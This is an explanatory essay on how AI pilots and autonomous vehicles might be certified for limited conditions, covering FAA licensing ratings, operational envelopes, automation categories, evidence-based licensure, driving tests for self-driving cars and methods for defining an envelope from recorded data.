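# Certifying an AI pilot for limited conditions: operational envelopes, staged tests and human takeover

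## What does it mean to certify a pilot for some conditions only?

Aviation authorities rarely license anyone to fly every aircraft in all weather. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first issues a pilot certificate and later adds ratings, which widen the range of aircraft or conditions the pilot may fly in. Someone with only a private pilot certificate may fly friends across the country on a clear day but may not fly into cloud without an instrument rating, which requires more training and another test.

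If a pilot without an instrument rating is an hour from home and the cloud ahead starts to sink towards the hills, the pilot must stay out of it by turning back, going round, or landing somewhere else to wait. The restriction matters because visual-only pilots lost control of the aircraft when experimenters put them into simulated cloud. Compliance depends almost entirely on the pilot, since nobody on the ground can stop them from continuing and usually nobody in the next seat has the missing rating.

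An AI pilot is software that steers, navigates and avoids other traffic without a person at the controls. Suppose its developers can show that it does this well in clear weather, but not yet in cloud. An authority could refuse to approve the software until it can handle all conditions, or approve it for clear weather only, provided a human with wider qualifications takes over when the weather worsens. The second arrangement is *conditionally trusted autonomy*, in which the system may act without constant supervision only within a stated set of conditions. This set is its *operational envelope*, which regulators often call an "operational design domain" (ODD). Besides weather, it can cover place, traffic, the task and the state of the aircraft.

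An operational envelope differs from a *flight envelope*, which is the set of physical limits of the aircraft, such as how slowly it can fly before the wing stalls and how much load the structure will bear. A pilot with no instrument rating who cruises level through cloud is well outside the operational envelope, though the aeroplane is well inside its flight envelope. A pilot who stalls in clear weather has left the flight envelope while still within the operational one. Software that prevents stalls therefore does nothing to keep an aircraft out of weather in which nobody has tested its pilot.

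### The rules and the weather

Under visual flight rules (VFR), a pilot keeps the aircraft level, navigates and avoids other traffic mainly by looking out of the window. Instrument flight rules (IFR) let a pilot fly by the instruments instead, through cloud if necessary. Weather good enough for flight under VFR is called visual meteorological conditions (VMC), and anything worse is called instrument meteorological conditions (IMC). People often confuse the rules with the weather. CFI Notebook's *Visual Flight Rules*, a page on a flight instructor's website, explains that a pilot on an IFR flight plan may fly a visual approach to the runway in VMC, and that the approach is still an IFR procedure.

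Flying's *How to Meet Instrument Rating Requirements* describes IMC in everyday terms as weather without visual cues, but weather can legally count as IMC while a pilot still has some. The FAA's *Basic VFR weather minimums*, section 91.155 of the federal air regulations, sets the legal limits separately for each class of airspace. In Class E airspace below 10,000 feet, where much light-aircraft flying takes place, a VFR pilot needs a flight visibility of 3 statute miles (about 4.8 kilometres), according to the table in RisingUp's *Basic VFR weather minimums*, an unofficial copy of the same section. The pilot must also stay at least 500 feet below any cloud, 1,000 feet above it and 2,000 feet to the side of it. Around an airport whose controlled airspace reaches the ground, VFR pilots also may not fly beneath a cloud ceiling lower than 1,000 feet, or take off or land with less than 3 statute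 miles of visibility.

So a pilot flying 300 feet below cloud in that airspace, who can clearly see mountains 30 miles away, has left VMC without losing any visual cues. The margin gives pilots time to see another aircraft that drops out of the cloud. The minimums also vary with circumstances. In Class B airspace, around the busiest airports, the same 3 miles apply but the pilot only has to stay clear of cloud. A helicopter pilot flying low in uncontrolled airspace, close to the landing place, may fly with half a mile of visibility. A separate section allows exceptions called special VFR. This is about the simplest operational envelope in aviation, and checking whether a flight is inside it already takes a table of altitudes, airspace classes, times of day and kinds of aircraft.

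### How a person earns wider conditions

Human pilots widen their envelope in steps. eCFR's *Part 61*, the government's continuously updated online text of the licensing rules, lists the requirements for each step, down to the number of landings. The hours below are for a single-engine aeroplane, from the text of 8 July 2026.

A student pilot may fly alone before taking any government test, within limits that an instructor who knows the student sets individually, often for one trip at a time. The instructor first gives the student a written test on the rules, the airport and the aircraft, and goes through every wrong answer. The student also practises fifteen listed kinds of manoeuvre and procedure in the air, including stall recovery and approaches with a simulated engine failure, until the instructor judges the flying safe. The instructor then signs the student's logbook for one make and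 model of aircraft. For 90 days, the signature lets the student fly alone with the ground in sight, in visibility of at least 3 statute miles by day or 5 by night, and within any further limits the instructor has written in the logbook. Night flying requires separate training at the airport where the student will fly, and a separate signature. For most trips of more than 25 nautical miles, the instructor must check the student's planning and the current and forecast weather, and sign for that one flight.

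A private pilot certificate replaces an instructor's personal supervision with a general permission to fly. The applicant must be at least 17 and must log at least 40 hours of flight, including 20 with an instructor and 10 alone. The training covers navigation, night flying, slow flight and stalls, and emergencies. The applicant must then pass a knowledge test and a practical test, in which an examiner asks questions and observes the applicant's flying. An applicant who fails one area of operation fails the whole practical test. The applicant must complete the tasks within the standards and also demonstrate "sound judgment". The new private pilot may then carry passengers, though not for pay, and decides without an instructor whether the weather is suitable for a flight.

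Applicants for a private pilot certificate must spend three of the 40 hours flying solely by instruments, practising level flight, turns, climbs, descents and recovery from unusual attitudes. The FAA forbids private pilots to fly in cloud without a further rating, but it makes them practise the skills they would need if they entered it by accident.

It can also issue a restricted certificate to a pilot who has not done all the usual training. Someone who lives and trains in Alaska and has done no night flying can get a certificate marked "Night flying prohibited", which becomes invalid after 12 months unless the pilot makes up the training. A pilot on a small island, who cannot fly the usual cross-country exercises without crossing a long stretch of open water, may get one that bars carrying passengers more than 10 nautical miles from the island. Each restriction creates a small operational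 envelope, the first limited by time of day and the second by distance from the island, and the pilot can have it removed by doing the missing training.

The FAA requires an instrument rating to fly under IFR or in weather below the VFR minimums, which includes flying in cloud. A pilot who files an IFR flight plan on a sunny day therefore needs the rating too. An applicant must hold a private certificate, or be applying for one at the same time, and must normally log 50 hours of cross-country flight as pilot in command, the person responsible for the flight. The applicant also needs 40 hours of instrument time, at least 15 of them with an instructor. The ground course covers the instrument rules, air traffic control procedures, approach charts and how to recognize dangerous weather. One training flight must cover 250 nautical miles under IFR, with an instrument approach at each airport, which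 is a published procedure for descending to the runway by reference to the instruments. The flight must include three different kinds of approach. The applicant must then pass another knowledge test and another practical test.

These requirements don't oblige the applicant to enter a real cloud. The 40 hours may be "actual or simulated". A pilot can wear a device that blocks the view outside, such as a hood, while the instructor keeps a lookout, and up to 20 of the hours can come from a simulator, or 30 in a course at a certificated training centre. The FAA evidently trusts people to carry the skill over to real cloud. That is reasonable for a person, because a hood blocks the view much as cloud does. It is less obviously reasonable for software that flies by cameras, because thin cloud might give it a picture unlike any in its training data, and a developer would have trouble reproducing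 that with a hood.

The permission also lapses without recent practice. To use the rating, a pilot must have flown six instrument approaches in the six calendar months before the month of the flight, and practised holding procedures and intercepting and tracking a course by electronic navigation. All of this can be done in a simulator. Pilots who have not met this requirement for more than six months must pass an instrument proficiency check with an examiner, an instructor or another authorised person before they fly in cloud again. Similar but milder rules apply to flying in clear weather. A pilot needs three take-offs and landings in the past 90 days to carry passengers, and three at night to carry them after dark. Most pilots also fly a review with an instructor every 24 months.

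Type ratings limit which aircraft a pilot may fly and leave nearly all weather limits to other rules. A pilot in command needs one for each type of large aircraft or turbojet aeroplane, and for each type of powered-lift aircraft, which take off vertically and cruise on wings. An instructor certifies that the applicant knows the subject matter and can fly to the standard of an airline transport pilot, the highest grade of certificate. The practical test uses the same standard and normally takes place in actual or simulated instrument conditions. If the test aircraft cannot do the instrument manoeuvres, the rating is marked "VFR only". When a pilot who already has type ratings earns an instrument rating, the same limitation is added for each type in which the pilot has not demonstrated instrument competence. The FAA does not assume that instrument flying skill carries over from one of these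 aircraft to another.

A pilot with little relevant experience who takes the whole type-rating test in a simulator can receive a rating that doesn't allow them to command the real aircraft. To remove that limitation, the pilot must fly 25 hours under the direct observation of someone with the full rating.

A related clause covers aircraft with a "simplified flight controls designation", in which automation does much of what a pilot's hands and feet do in a conventional aeroplane. A person who takes the practical test in one may then fly only that make and model, and needs more training, or in some cases another test, to fly a different one. The FAA seems to tie a licence more closely to a particular aircraft when automation does more of the flying.

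### Aircraft, pilot and operator

For a flight to be legal, the FAA must have licensed the pilot and approved the aircraft on evidence that its design is safe for its intended use. An airline or other company that sells flights to the public, unlike a private owner flying for pleasure, also needs FAA approval as an operator, which covers its procedures and training.

The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (September 2025), a ten-page statement of principles, divides the responsibilities in the same way. The manufacturer is responsible for providing systems that perform their intended function. The pilot is responsible for the safe conduct of a particular flight, with that aircraft, in the actual environment. A certificated operator has to support the pilot before and during the flight. No one is responsible for the environment itself, so the FAA controls it indirectly, through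 limits on the intended operation. The agency concedes that aircraft sometimes meet conditions outside the boundaries that the designer and the operator had in mind, and that the pilot then "must manage these situations with the capabilities available to them".

An AI pilot falls between the first two approvals. Because it is equipment, it would naturally be assessed as part of the aircraft's approval, where engineers ask how often a part fails and what happens when it does. But it would also have to do a pilot's work, such as judging whether the weather will hold, deciding whether to turn back, and dealing with whatever its designers failed to foresee. The FAA examines those abilities in people under Part 61, but it objects to treating automation as a person, so it is unlikely to have an examiner test the software as a pilot. The human who remains on board is also hard to certify, because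 the FAA assumes that pilots need the knowledge and skill to manage their automation but acknowledges that no method yet exists for working out which of the old skills they could safely give up.

### Four categories of automation

In the FAA's view, designers automate tasks, and phrases like "autonomous aircraft" are too broad to base requirements on. A task may involve control, such as holding a speed, or information, such as calculating the remaining fuel. A large task like navigating may need to be split up before anyone can say which parts the machine does and which the pilot does. The FAA then puts the automation of each task in one of four categories.

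| Category | Can the automation perform the task? | Must the pilot supervise it? | Can the pilot perform the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive | No, it helps the pilot | Yes | Yes |
| Supervised | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Alternative | Yes, but perhaps not in all conditions | Not while it is operating | Yes |
| Autonomous | Yes, and it must cope with all possible conditions | No | No |

With supervised automation, the pilot watches throughout, ready to correct the system or take back the task. The approval can rely on that vigilance, but the pilot gets no rest from the task. With autonomous automation, nobody can step in, so the system must respond appropriately to every operational condition it could meet. This is very hard to demonstrate for a task like keeping clear of other aircraft.

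When an AI pilot is approved only for clear weather and a human flies in all other conditions, the arrangement is *alternative* automation. It is the only one of the four categories whose definition divides the work according to the conditions. The human may attend to something else while the weather is clear.

However, the definition does not specify who must notice that the conditions have changed. A pilot who is allowed to look away can hardly do this alone, so the machine must do at least part of the monitoring and detect when conditions exceed its limits. The categories also apply task by task, and an AI pilot performs many tasks at once. Its steering might count as alternative and its radio work as supervised, with different conditions for each. The FAA warns that the combined complexity of the automated tasks can become a significant risk in itself, because the human pilot has to predict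 what they will do together early enough to intervene.

A developer who wants to build such a system and get it approved has four jobs. One is to state the envelope in terms as easy to check as 3 miles and 500 feet. The envelope will have to cover more than the weather table does, because the software may lack the common sense a human pilot has built up over a lifetime.

The aircraft also has to detect in flight when it reaches the edge of that envelope. Student pilots learn to estimate visibility by eye before they fly far from home alone. Software needs an equivalent, and it may have to rely on the same sensors that the weather is degrading.

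The human pilot has to receive control in time and be in practice at flying by hand. The FAA already worries that pilots who routinely use automation don't fly by hand enough to keep their skills. The problem is worse under alternative automation, because the human takes over in the harder conditions.

Finally, the regulator needs evidence that the other three jobs have succeeded. It accepts a test and some dozens of flight hours from a human pilot because examiners have flown with many people and have a fair idea of how well one good crosswind landing predicts the next. Examiners don't have that experience with AI pilots, and if they gained it, a software update could make what they learned no longer apply.

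## Can a licence designed for people be given to a machine?

Licensing authorities let people drive or fly long before anyone has seen them handle every situation they will meet. *Challenges for trustworthy autonomous vehicles* (2024), a paper in *Systems Engineering*, opens by asking why almost everyone accepts this, when a German learner may have had only nine hours of driving lessons. If a short test is enough for a person because the examiner can assume certain things about people, it may not be enough for an AI pilot.

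A licence is attractive because nobody can test an AI pilot in every situation. An authority that required such testing would never approve one, but without any testing it would have no grounds for approval. Licensing allows it to grant limited permission based on incomplete evidence.

### Evidence-based licensure

The most detailed proposal is *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (Tate, Grier and colleagues, 2016), from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research institute that works for the US Department of Defense. Under *evidence-based licensure*, an authority would license a machine for particular missions in particular environments once the authority had enough evidence for those missions and environments. Like a driving licence, such a licence would reflect enough assurance for its purpose but fall short of proof.

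The evidence goes into dependability cases. Each consists of a claim about how the system will behave, the evidence for it, and an argument connecting the two. For a drone, the claim might be that it will not crash into obstacles, which rests on a narrower claim that it can detect man-made structures in flight. The evidence can include mathematical proofs about the code, test results, the system's record in similar conditions and even the developer's record with earlier products. The argument has to show why this evidence supports the claim in the conditions that the licence covers. For instance, a hundred flights over farmland without a collision would be weak evidence that the drone can avoid power lines in a town.

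The tests also need marking, and Tate and colleagues propose doing this with "normative oracles". Each oracle combines a standard of good behaviour, a method of comparing what the system did with that standard, and a way to express the result. An oracle can mark an action without working out the best one in advance. For example, choosing a route across rough ground is difficult, but it is easy to see that a vehicle has got stuck. The same oracle can mark simulated and real flights, so evidence can build up from early development to daily use.

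Developers may be tempted to build a useful test oracle into the product so that it corrects its own errors, but they then need a new check on the correction. On the Boeing 787, developers put a check for misaligned transponder data into the software that handled the misalignment. They set no standard for that software and didn't monitor it in testing, so they never learned how often the data was misaligned or how long recovery took.

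The licence then widens in steps. Tate and colleagues imagine a reconnaissance drone that plans its own route. High wind pushes it off its path and makes its speed estimate less accurate, so it may hit trees or buildings. Its first licence covers light wind over flat ground. The next covers stronger wind or ground with obstacles, but not both. The drone gets a general licence only after that. The middle step is sensible because the two difficulties make each other worse. Drifting ten metres is harmless over an empty field but could destroy the drone beside a power line. The operator can begin work as soon as the permitted conditions are wide enough to be useful, and data from those flights count towards the next licence.

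The process can also be reversed. If a system that learns in service starts to depart from its oracles, the operator can recall it for testing. The authority may then narrow its licence, or the developer may reset it to its original state.

Tate (2019), in *Assured Dependability for Autonomous Systems*, adds that an authority might certify only certain combinations of human and machine, because only those work dependably. An AI pilot might then be licensed to fly in clear weather, but only with a safety pilot who has trained on that system.

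Tate also wants testers to examine the system's reasoning. If a drone hits a tree, testers should be able to tell whether it failed to detect the tree, failed to classify it, lacked the information that trees are solid, planned a bad path, or hit the tree to avoid something worse. A certifier who knew that the system behaved well for the right reasons could have some confidence in how it would behave in untested situations.

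This last step matters a great deal but is the least developed. Testers can inspect what passes between separate modules for seeing and planning, but a single large neural network may have no identifiable point at which it represents the tree as "a tree". Tate and colleagues conceded in 2016 that existing methods could not justify fielding systems that learn, and that the literature offered little on how to combine licences for separate modules into a licence for the whole system. Neither paper reports a trial of the method on a real system.

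### Giving the machine a driving test

Other advocates want something closer to an ordinary exam. Henry Liu, who runs the University of Michigan's test centre for automated vehicles, called for a national driver's test in an Associated Press interview (Krisher, 2024, *Self-driving cars should be required to pass a driver's test like humans*). Each vehicle would have to turn left without a green arrow, halt at a stop sign, and yield to a small pedestrian. Liu accepts that no test could prevent every crash, but he wants to keep the worst systems off the road. He expects a company ready for large-scale deployment to pass easily.

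An opinion piece in The Hill describes a two-part exam that Mcity has built for driving software. The first part has roughly 50 tests of basic competence, and the second covers a varied set of the most dangerous driving scenarios. When Mcity put commercial systems through the first part, it found several deficiencies that required changes to the software. The result is modest and comes from the test's own developers, but it suggests that even a basic exam can catch faults in commercial products.

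An exam might also reassure the public. *Driver's licenses for autonomous systems* (Pfotenhauer, Wentland and colleagues, *Science Robotics*, 2026) argues that familiar licensing routines such as driving exams may build more trust than technical checklists. This is plausible, since most passengers have taken a driving test and few will ever read a dependability case. But a familiar routine can build trust even in an unsafe machine.

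TUM's *Autonomous Driver Licence* (2025), a scheme for a motor show in Munich, illustrates the risk that spectators could easily mistake a ceremonial licence for legal permission. The inspection company DEKRA would test each company's automated driving functions before the show, and the organisers would then hand over a licence at a press event. The vehicles already needed approval to drive on the road with a safety driver. The organisers openly described the handover as "symbolic", but the tests were meant to make the demonstration rides safe.

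In June 2026, Germany's technical inspection bodies, known as TÜV, tried a new, more rigorous examination method in real Berlin traffic with EDGAR, a research vehicle from the Technical University of Munich (All About Industries, *Autonomous driving testing methodology trialed under real traffic conditions*, 2026). Komarov (2026), in *Germany just gave self-driving cars their first real exam*, reports that EDGAR drove the route three times while three independent teams scored it. Repeating the test this way can show whether the result depends on who is marking, which any authority would need to know before basing a decision on it.

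Missy Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot who now directs George Mason University's autonomy and robotics centre, has argued that driverless cars should pass a vision test adapted from the one for human drivers (*What a Navy Pilot Says About Driverless Cars*, 2018, a blog post about a radio interview). California tested human drivers' eyesight but not the software that combines a car's radar, laser and ultrasound signals.

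In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026), Cummings describes an experiment that amounts to a vision test for cars, although she doesn't present it as a licensing exam. Her team had cars in hands-free mode drive at an inflatable dummy at 40 miles per hour a couple of hundred times. One driver-assistance system on the market could not reliably detect the dummy. An examiner can test a person's vision with letters on a chart, on the assumption that anyone who can read them will also recognise a pedestrian. The examiner can't assume this of a car, and so has to test directly whether it detects pedestrians.

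### What the examiner takes for granted

Sivak and Schoettle (2015), in *Should We Require Licensing Tests and Graduated Licensing for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, expected computer vision to pass even a strict eye test. They were more worried about whether it could recognise a fallen power line or a flooded road. No US state tested human drivers on this, presumably because all humans are good at it. Computer vision has improved greatly since 2015, so these examples may be out of date, but licensing exams still don't test this skill.

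The rules for most skilled work have the same gap. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, point out that regulations take human capabilities and attitudes for granted. Everyone assumes that a trained pilot will behave professionally, and no system requirement spells out what that means. When software takes over the pilot's work, these unwritten expectations are missing from its specification. They give the example of an automated air traffic control system that prevents collisions by grounding all aircraft, a solution that a human controller would know was wrong without being told.

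When an applicant lands well in a crosswind, the examiner learns that they have some skill with the controls. The examiner also knows, without testing it, that the applicant would notice the smell of smoke, would see that a runway with a lorry on it is unusable, and wants to get home alive. People who can learn to land an aeroplane nearly always have these other qualities too, so a short checkride is a fair sample of how they would fly. Software can land well in a crosswind and have no response to smoke. When it passes the checkride, the examiner has learned how it handles the manoeuvres tested and perhaps others much like them. I think this is the best argument against licensing software the way we license people, and a harder checkride would only partly answer it.

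*A driver test for self driving cars* (2016), a post on an engineering blog, identifies maturity as the missing requirement. Much of safe driving is judgement, so the post calls for an argument that a car is the equivalent of "being 16" before it gets even a learner's permit. The FAA's minimum age for private pilots serves a similar purpose. Age is a crude measure of judgement in people, and software has no comparable measure. In the armed forces, the assumption of good judgement is more personal. According to *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots*, a naval commander who declares a pilot fully qualified is trusting that pilot's decisions in abnormal conditions.

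One response is to test the assumed abilities directly. De Freitas, Censi and colleagues (2021), in *From driverless dilemmas to more practical commonsense tests for automated vehicles*, argue for tests of common sense. Fisher and colleagues would have developers derive the software's requirements from how people qualify for the same task. They sort these requirements into three layers. The lowest covers reactions, such as an autopilot's corrections, the next covers rules, such as the rules of the air, and the highest covers the principles that pilots call airmanship, which apply when no rule fits. The FAA's licensing rules supply plenty of material for the lower two layers but little more than the phrase "sound judgment" for the highest. Commonsense tests can also cover only the abilities that someone thought to list, whereas an examiner's assumptions about a person include the others.

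A restricted licence also relies on the pilot's ability to recognise when its limits apply. The FAA can mark a certificate "Night flying prohibited" without testing whether the pilot can recognise night. London and Danks, in *Regulating Autonomous Systems*, observe that a driver using cruise control must judge whether the road is suitable, while an autonomous vehicle must identify its context itself. An exam for an AI pilot therefore has to test both how well the AI detects the limits of its licence and how well it flies within them.

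The FAA objects more generally to describing automation as if it were a person. Its 2025 framework includes the principle "Automation is a tool, not a person", and the agency discourages words like "teaming" and "assistant" because they can give people a false picture of what a system can do. The word "licence" can mislead people in the same way. A captain who hears that a human co-pilot has an instrument rating can safely assume that the co-pilot will mention smoke in the cockpit, but might assume the same of software with that rating, with much less reason.

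This objection is to examining software as though it were a person, and it doesn't affect most of evidence-based licensure. An authority can still limit a tool to clear weather and relax the limit as evidence comes in. Writing that limit into the aircraft's approval would also fit the FAA's aim of using existing rules where possible, with small changes where necessary.

### Copies, updates and repeated exams

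If examiners miss a dangerous weakness in one applicant out of a hundred, about ten of every 1,000 licensed human pilots will have one, and the weaknesses will mostly differ. If a single AI pilot flies 1,000 aircraft and its examiners are equally likely to miss a dangerous fault, there is a one in a hundred chance that all the aircraft have the fault, and otherwise none do. The average is ten in both cases, but a single bank of fog could trigger the shared fault in many aircraft on the same afternoon.

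A single event has already affected a whole fleet of robotaxis. Cummings recalls that during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped and gridlocked the city while they waited for instructions from remote operators. Stopping may have been reasonable for any one car, but an examiner who tested one car at a time would not have discovered that the fleet could cause gridlock by stopping all at once.

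Human pilots can share weaknesses too, usually through their training. Bauranov (2026) recounts in *A Crash Course for Robotaxis* how the crew of Air France Flight 447 held their aircraft in a stall in 2009 after its speed sensors iced up. Aviation authorities then required airline pilots around the world to train for high-altitude stalls. So aviation has long experience of correcting faults across a whole population, and Bauranov, a consultant and former aviation safety researcher, wants regulators to do the same for robotaxis.

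His main example is a Cruise robotaxi that ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023, after another driver had knocked her into its path. The software didn't detect her underneath the car, began to pull over and dragged her 20 feet. Cruise left the dragging out of its crash report, lost its operating permit and eventually closed. Eight months after the accident, a Waymo car hit a metal barrier, tried to pull over, and pushed the barrier along five parked vehicles. The two companies had separate software, but both cars moved after a collision when they should have stayed put, and taking away Cruise's permit did nothing to fix the problem in Waymo's cars.

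Bauranov models his remedy on the FAA's airworthiness directives. The regulator would describe the unsafe behaviour, and every company would have to show by a deadline that its vehicles no longer did it. His cases establish that similar failures recur, but not how often. By his figures, Waymo had two fatalities in 200 million miles, a somewhat better rate than human drivers have.

Software updates create a different problem, because a developer can replace an AI pilot overnight with no visible change to the aircraft, whereas a human pilot's habits change slowly. Tate and colleagues warn that a design change can invalidate the arguments behind an existing licence, so that developers face a "double effort" of making the change and then licensing the result. The licence would have to name a software version, much as a type rating names an aircraft, and the developer would have to repeat at least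 the tests whose results the change could affect.

Despite these drawbacks, software is far easier to examine than a person. An applicant for a pilot certificate gets tired and remembers the last attempt. A tester can reset software, run the same approach thousands of times with small changes in the wind, and replay the data from an accident to a new version. A human driver who approached the dummy in Cummings's tests a couple of hundred times would almost certainly have learned to expect it. Repeated testing makes up for some of what the examiner can no longer assume, but it helps less where the simulator is inaccurate or an AI system behaves differently under test. Cummings also points out that a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can answer the same question differently each time, so one successful run of such a system proves little.

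### Which parts of the licence survive

The limits in a pilot's licence are the part that best carries over to a machine. A rule against flying in cloud, for example, makes sense for either a human or a machine pilot, provided something on board can detect the cloud.

Staged privileges are still useful for a machine, but their purpose changes. Sivak and Schoettle argue that the logic of graduated licensing for teenagers doesn't fit machines. Easy driving makes a teenager better at hard driving, but a car that lacks the sensors for night driving won't gain them by driving in daylight. Tate and colleagues, however, expect success in easier modes to raise confidence in harder ones. Both views can be right, because stages train a human learner and also give the authority evidence. Only the second purpose applies to software that doesn't learn in service. The authority would learn something from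 five hundred hours of clear-weather flight about how an AI pilot will navigate in cloud, but almost nothing about whether its cameras can find a runway in fog. Sivak and Schoettle do accept a restricted licence for a vehicle whose maker excludes night and snow, with a new test when its hardware or software improves.

Recency rules need a new trigger for an AI pilot. The FAA requires instrument pilots to keep in practice because people's skills fade. Fixed software doesn't lose skill, though the sensors it relies on wear and the airports it uses change. Tate and colleagues suggest retesting at intervals, after particular events, or both. For an AI pilot, a new camera or a rebuilt runway would be a better reason to retest than the passage of time. The skills of the human who takes over from it still fade without practice.

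Revoking an AI pilot's licence can remove a danger more effectively than revoking a person's, because an authority can ground every copy at once. But the threat of revocation gives a human pilot a reason to be careful, and it has no such effect on software, which has no career to protect. California had a similar problem with driverless cars, because police could issue traffic tickets only to a licensed human driver. newmobility.news' *No driver, no excuse* (2026) reports that the state decided to let police penalise the manufacturer directly from the summer of 2026. Penalties for an AI pilot would likewise have to fall on a company. The threat of losing its permission to operate can deter a company, but the company can also leave the worst part of a crash out of its report, as Cruise did.

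## How is an operational envelope written so that it can be checked?

A checkable envelope specifies a quantity, its limit and what measures it. An experienced pilot can follow the instruction "fly only in good weather", but a computer can't check it. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) gives a small example of a checkable envelope, for a machine-learned program that estimates a helicopter's weight from 14 flight parameters, sampled twice a second over 25 time steps. The program must output "validity=True" when those inputs lie inside its envelope and "validity=False" when they don't. A tester can feed it inputs from either side of the boundary and see whether the flag changes.

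### From a description of the job to a table

The car industry developed the idea first. SAE International's standard J3016 defines terms for automated driving, including the operational design domain. The definition quoted in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) lets an envelope require or rule out particular features of the road. In 2020 the British Standards Institution published PAS 1883, a taxonomy of what an envelope may need to mention. The international standard ISO 34503, published in 2023, sets out a format for writing the envelope as a table.

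Aviation could not simply adopt these documents. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) points out that aviation regulators work differently from those for cars and demand stricter assurance, and that any new standard has to fit the existing methods of assessing aircraft safety. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also calls the conditions for the whole system its "operational domain" and keeps "operational design domain" (ODD) for the machine-learned part inside it, so a car engineer and an aircraft engineer can mean different things by "ODD". The operational envelope of an AI pilot corresponds to EASA's operational domain.

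EASA's draft guidance tells developers to define both domains but not how. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure. It builds on earlier work at the same institute, the German Aerospace Center, in which Stefani, Anilkumar Girija and colleagues derived an envelope for collision avoidance from a description of how the system would be used (*From the Concept of Operations towards an Operational Design Domain*, 2023).

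This description is the *concept of operations*. It identifies the users, their tasks, and how the people and the machine divide the work. It also contains scenarios that a reader without technical training can follow, some of which must take the system outside its intended conditions. Suppose a company wants to carry parcels between two small airports by day in an uncrewed turboprop, with a remote pilot on the ground who can take over. One scenario would be an ordinary flight, and another might be a flight in which haze thickens halfway through.

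The developer then goes through the scenarios and sorts everything that could matter under three headings. Scenery covers fixed things like runways and hills. Environment covers weather, light and radio connections. Dynamic elements are other aircraft and the state of the aircraft itself. Each item becomes a row in a table, with a value, a unit and a qualifier that marks it as included or excluded. Experts review the table and compare it with existing standards. If they add a condition that no scenario mentions, the developer has to revise the scenarios.

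In this table, marking a value "included" means that the system works at that value in combination with every other included value. Including both crosswinds up to 12 knots and damp runways therefore means that the system can land safely on a damp runway in a 12-knot crosswind. Anything missing from the table is assumed to make no difference, and the developer has to validate that assumption.

For the machine-learned part, Werner and colleagues repeat the exercise in finer detail and add two columns. One records the sensor that supplies each parameter. The other records how the parameter's values are distributed, because a model's test score predicts its performance only on inputs drawn from the same distribution as the test. If nearly all the test images show a runway at noon, the score is weak evidence of how the model will perform at five in the afternoon, even though the envelope permits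 both times.

### Corners that nobody has flown

An envelope written as a list of separate ranges includes combinations of values that don't occur in real flights. Kaakai and colleagues illustrate this with a machine-learned function used at take-off. Its envelope allows speeds from zero to Mach 0.4 and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. These ranges include an aircraft standing still at 15,000 feet, which can't happen during a take-off because no runway is that high. They also include take-offs below sea level, which do happen, but too rarely to provide enough data. The developers therefore limit the model to altitudes of zero and above, and something else has to handle take-offs below sea level.

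The envelope can also be too small. Heavy cargo aircraft often take off faster than Mach 0.4, so if the envelope stops at that speed, either the function is not meant for cargo aircraft or someone left out a requirement. The developer may not find out which until a cargo operator starts using the function.

A missing parameter does more harm than a wrong limit. The take-off envelope lists speed and altitude but not air temperature. If all the training data come from cool days, a take-off on a hot day looks normal on both listed parameters, but the model's response may be wrong. Kaakai and colleagues call such inputs "novelty" data and warn that in-flight monitoring may never detect them. If the monitor could detect the difference, the engineers would already have made it a parameter. A second check can sometimes catch the effect, for instance when the model's output goes out of range. Otherwise,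 protection depends on engineers thinking carefully about which parameters to list.

Envelopes for camera-based landing have also included unrealistic combinations. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (2024) describes the permitted approach as a cone of positions and attitudes leading down to the runway, set by the ranges of six parameters. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha et al., 2026), an update of a public collection of runway images, reports that sampling from the earlier cone produced unrealistic landings, which made it hard to judge how models would perform in service. Bougacha et al. tightened the cone and divided it into segments.

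Covering all the realistic combinations of conditions is a bigger problem. If an envelope has ten conditions and a developer divides each into five bands, there are 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, combinations. If the conditions can be split into two groups of five that don't affect each other, the number falls to 2 × 5⁵, or 6,250. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) reviews methods that subdivide an envelope in similar ways, but finds no systematic process that connects them to EASA's demand for completeness. EASA also wants the data to be representative, meaning that conditions occur in the data about as often as in service. According to *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026), an earlier statistical check of representativeness covered only one feature.

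Testing conditions in separate groups is safe only if the groups are independent. A developer who puts sun angle in one group and runway state in the other will never test the glare of a low sun on a wet runway.

### Drawing the boundary from recorded data

A more basic difficulty with writing the envelope by hand is that it requires a complete specification of the operating conditions. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) observes that engineers mostly choose machine learning because they can't fully specify those conditions.

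*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) therefore derives the boundary from recorded states. Each state, such as a particular combination of altitude, climb rate and time to a possible collision, becomes an *anchor point*. The method centres a smooth bump on every anchor. The bump's height is 1 at the anchor and exp(−*d*²/2) at a distance of *d* bump-widths, which is about 0.61 at one width and 0.01 at three.

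To score a new state, the program combines the heights α₁, α₂, …, αₙ of all the bumps at that state as 1 − (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)…(1 − αₙ). If three nearby anchors have bumps with heights 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2 at that state, the score is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8. A state counts as inside the envelope if its score reaches a threshold.

The program sets the widths from the data. Where anchors lie close together, the bumps are wide enough to bridge the gaps between them, up to √(ln *N*) times the median gap for *N* anchors. An isolated anchor gets a much narrower bump, so that one odd flight doesn't add a large region to the envelope. If the developer also supplies states known to be outside the envelope, the program shrinks the most influential bumps until each of those states scores below a fixed cap. It then chooses the threshold using some recorded states it has held back. With a budget of 10%, the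 threshold should wrongly exclude no more than one in ten new states of the same kind.

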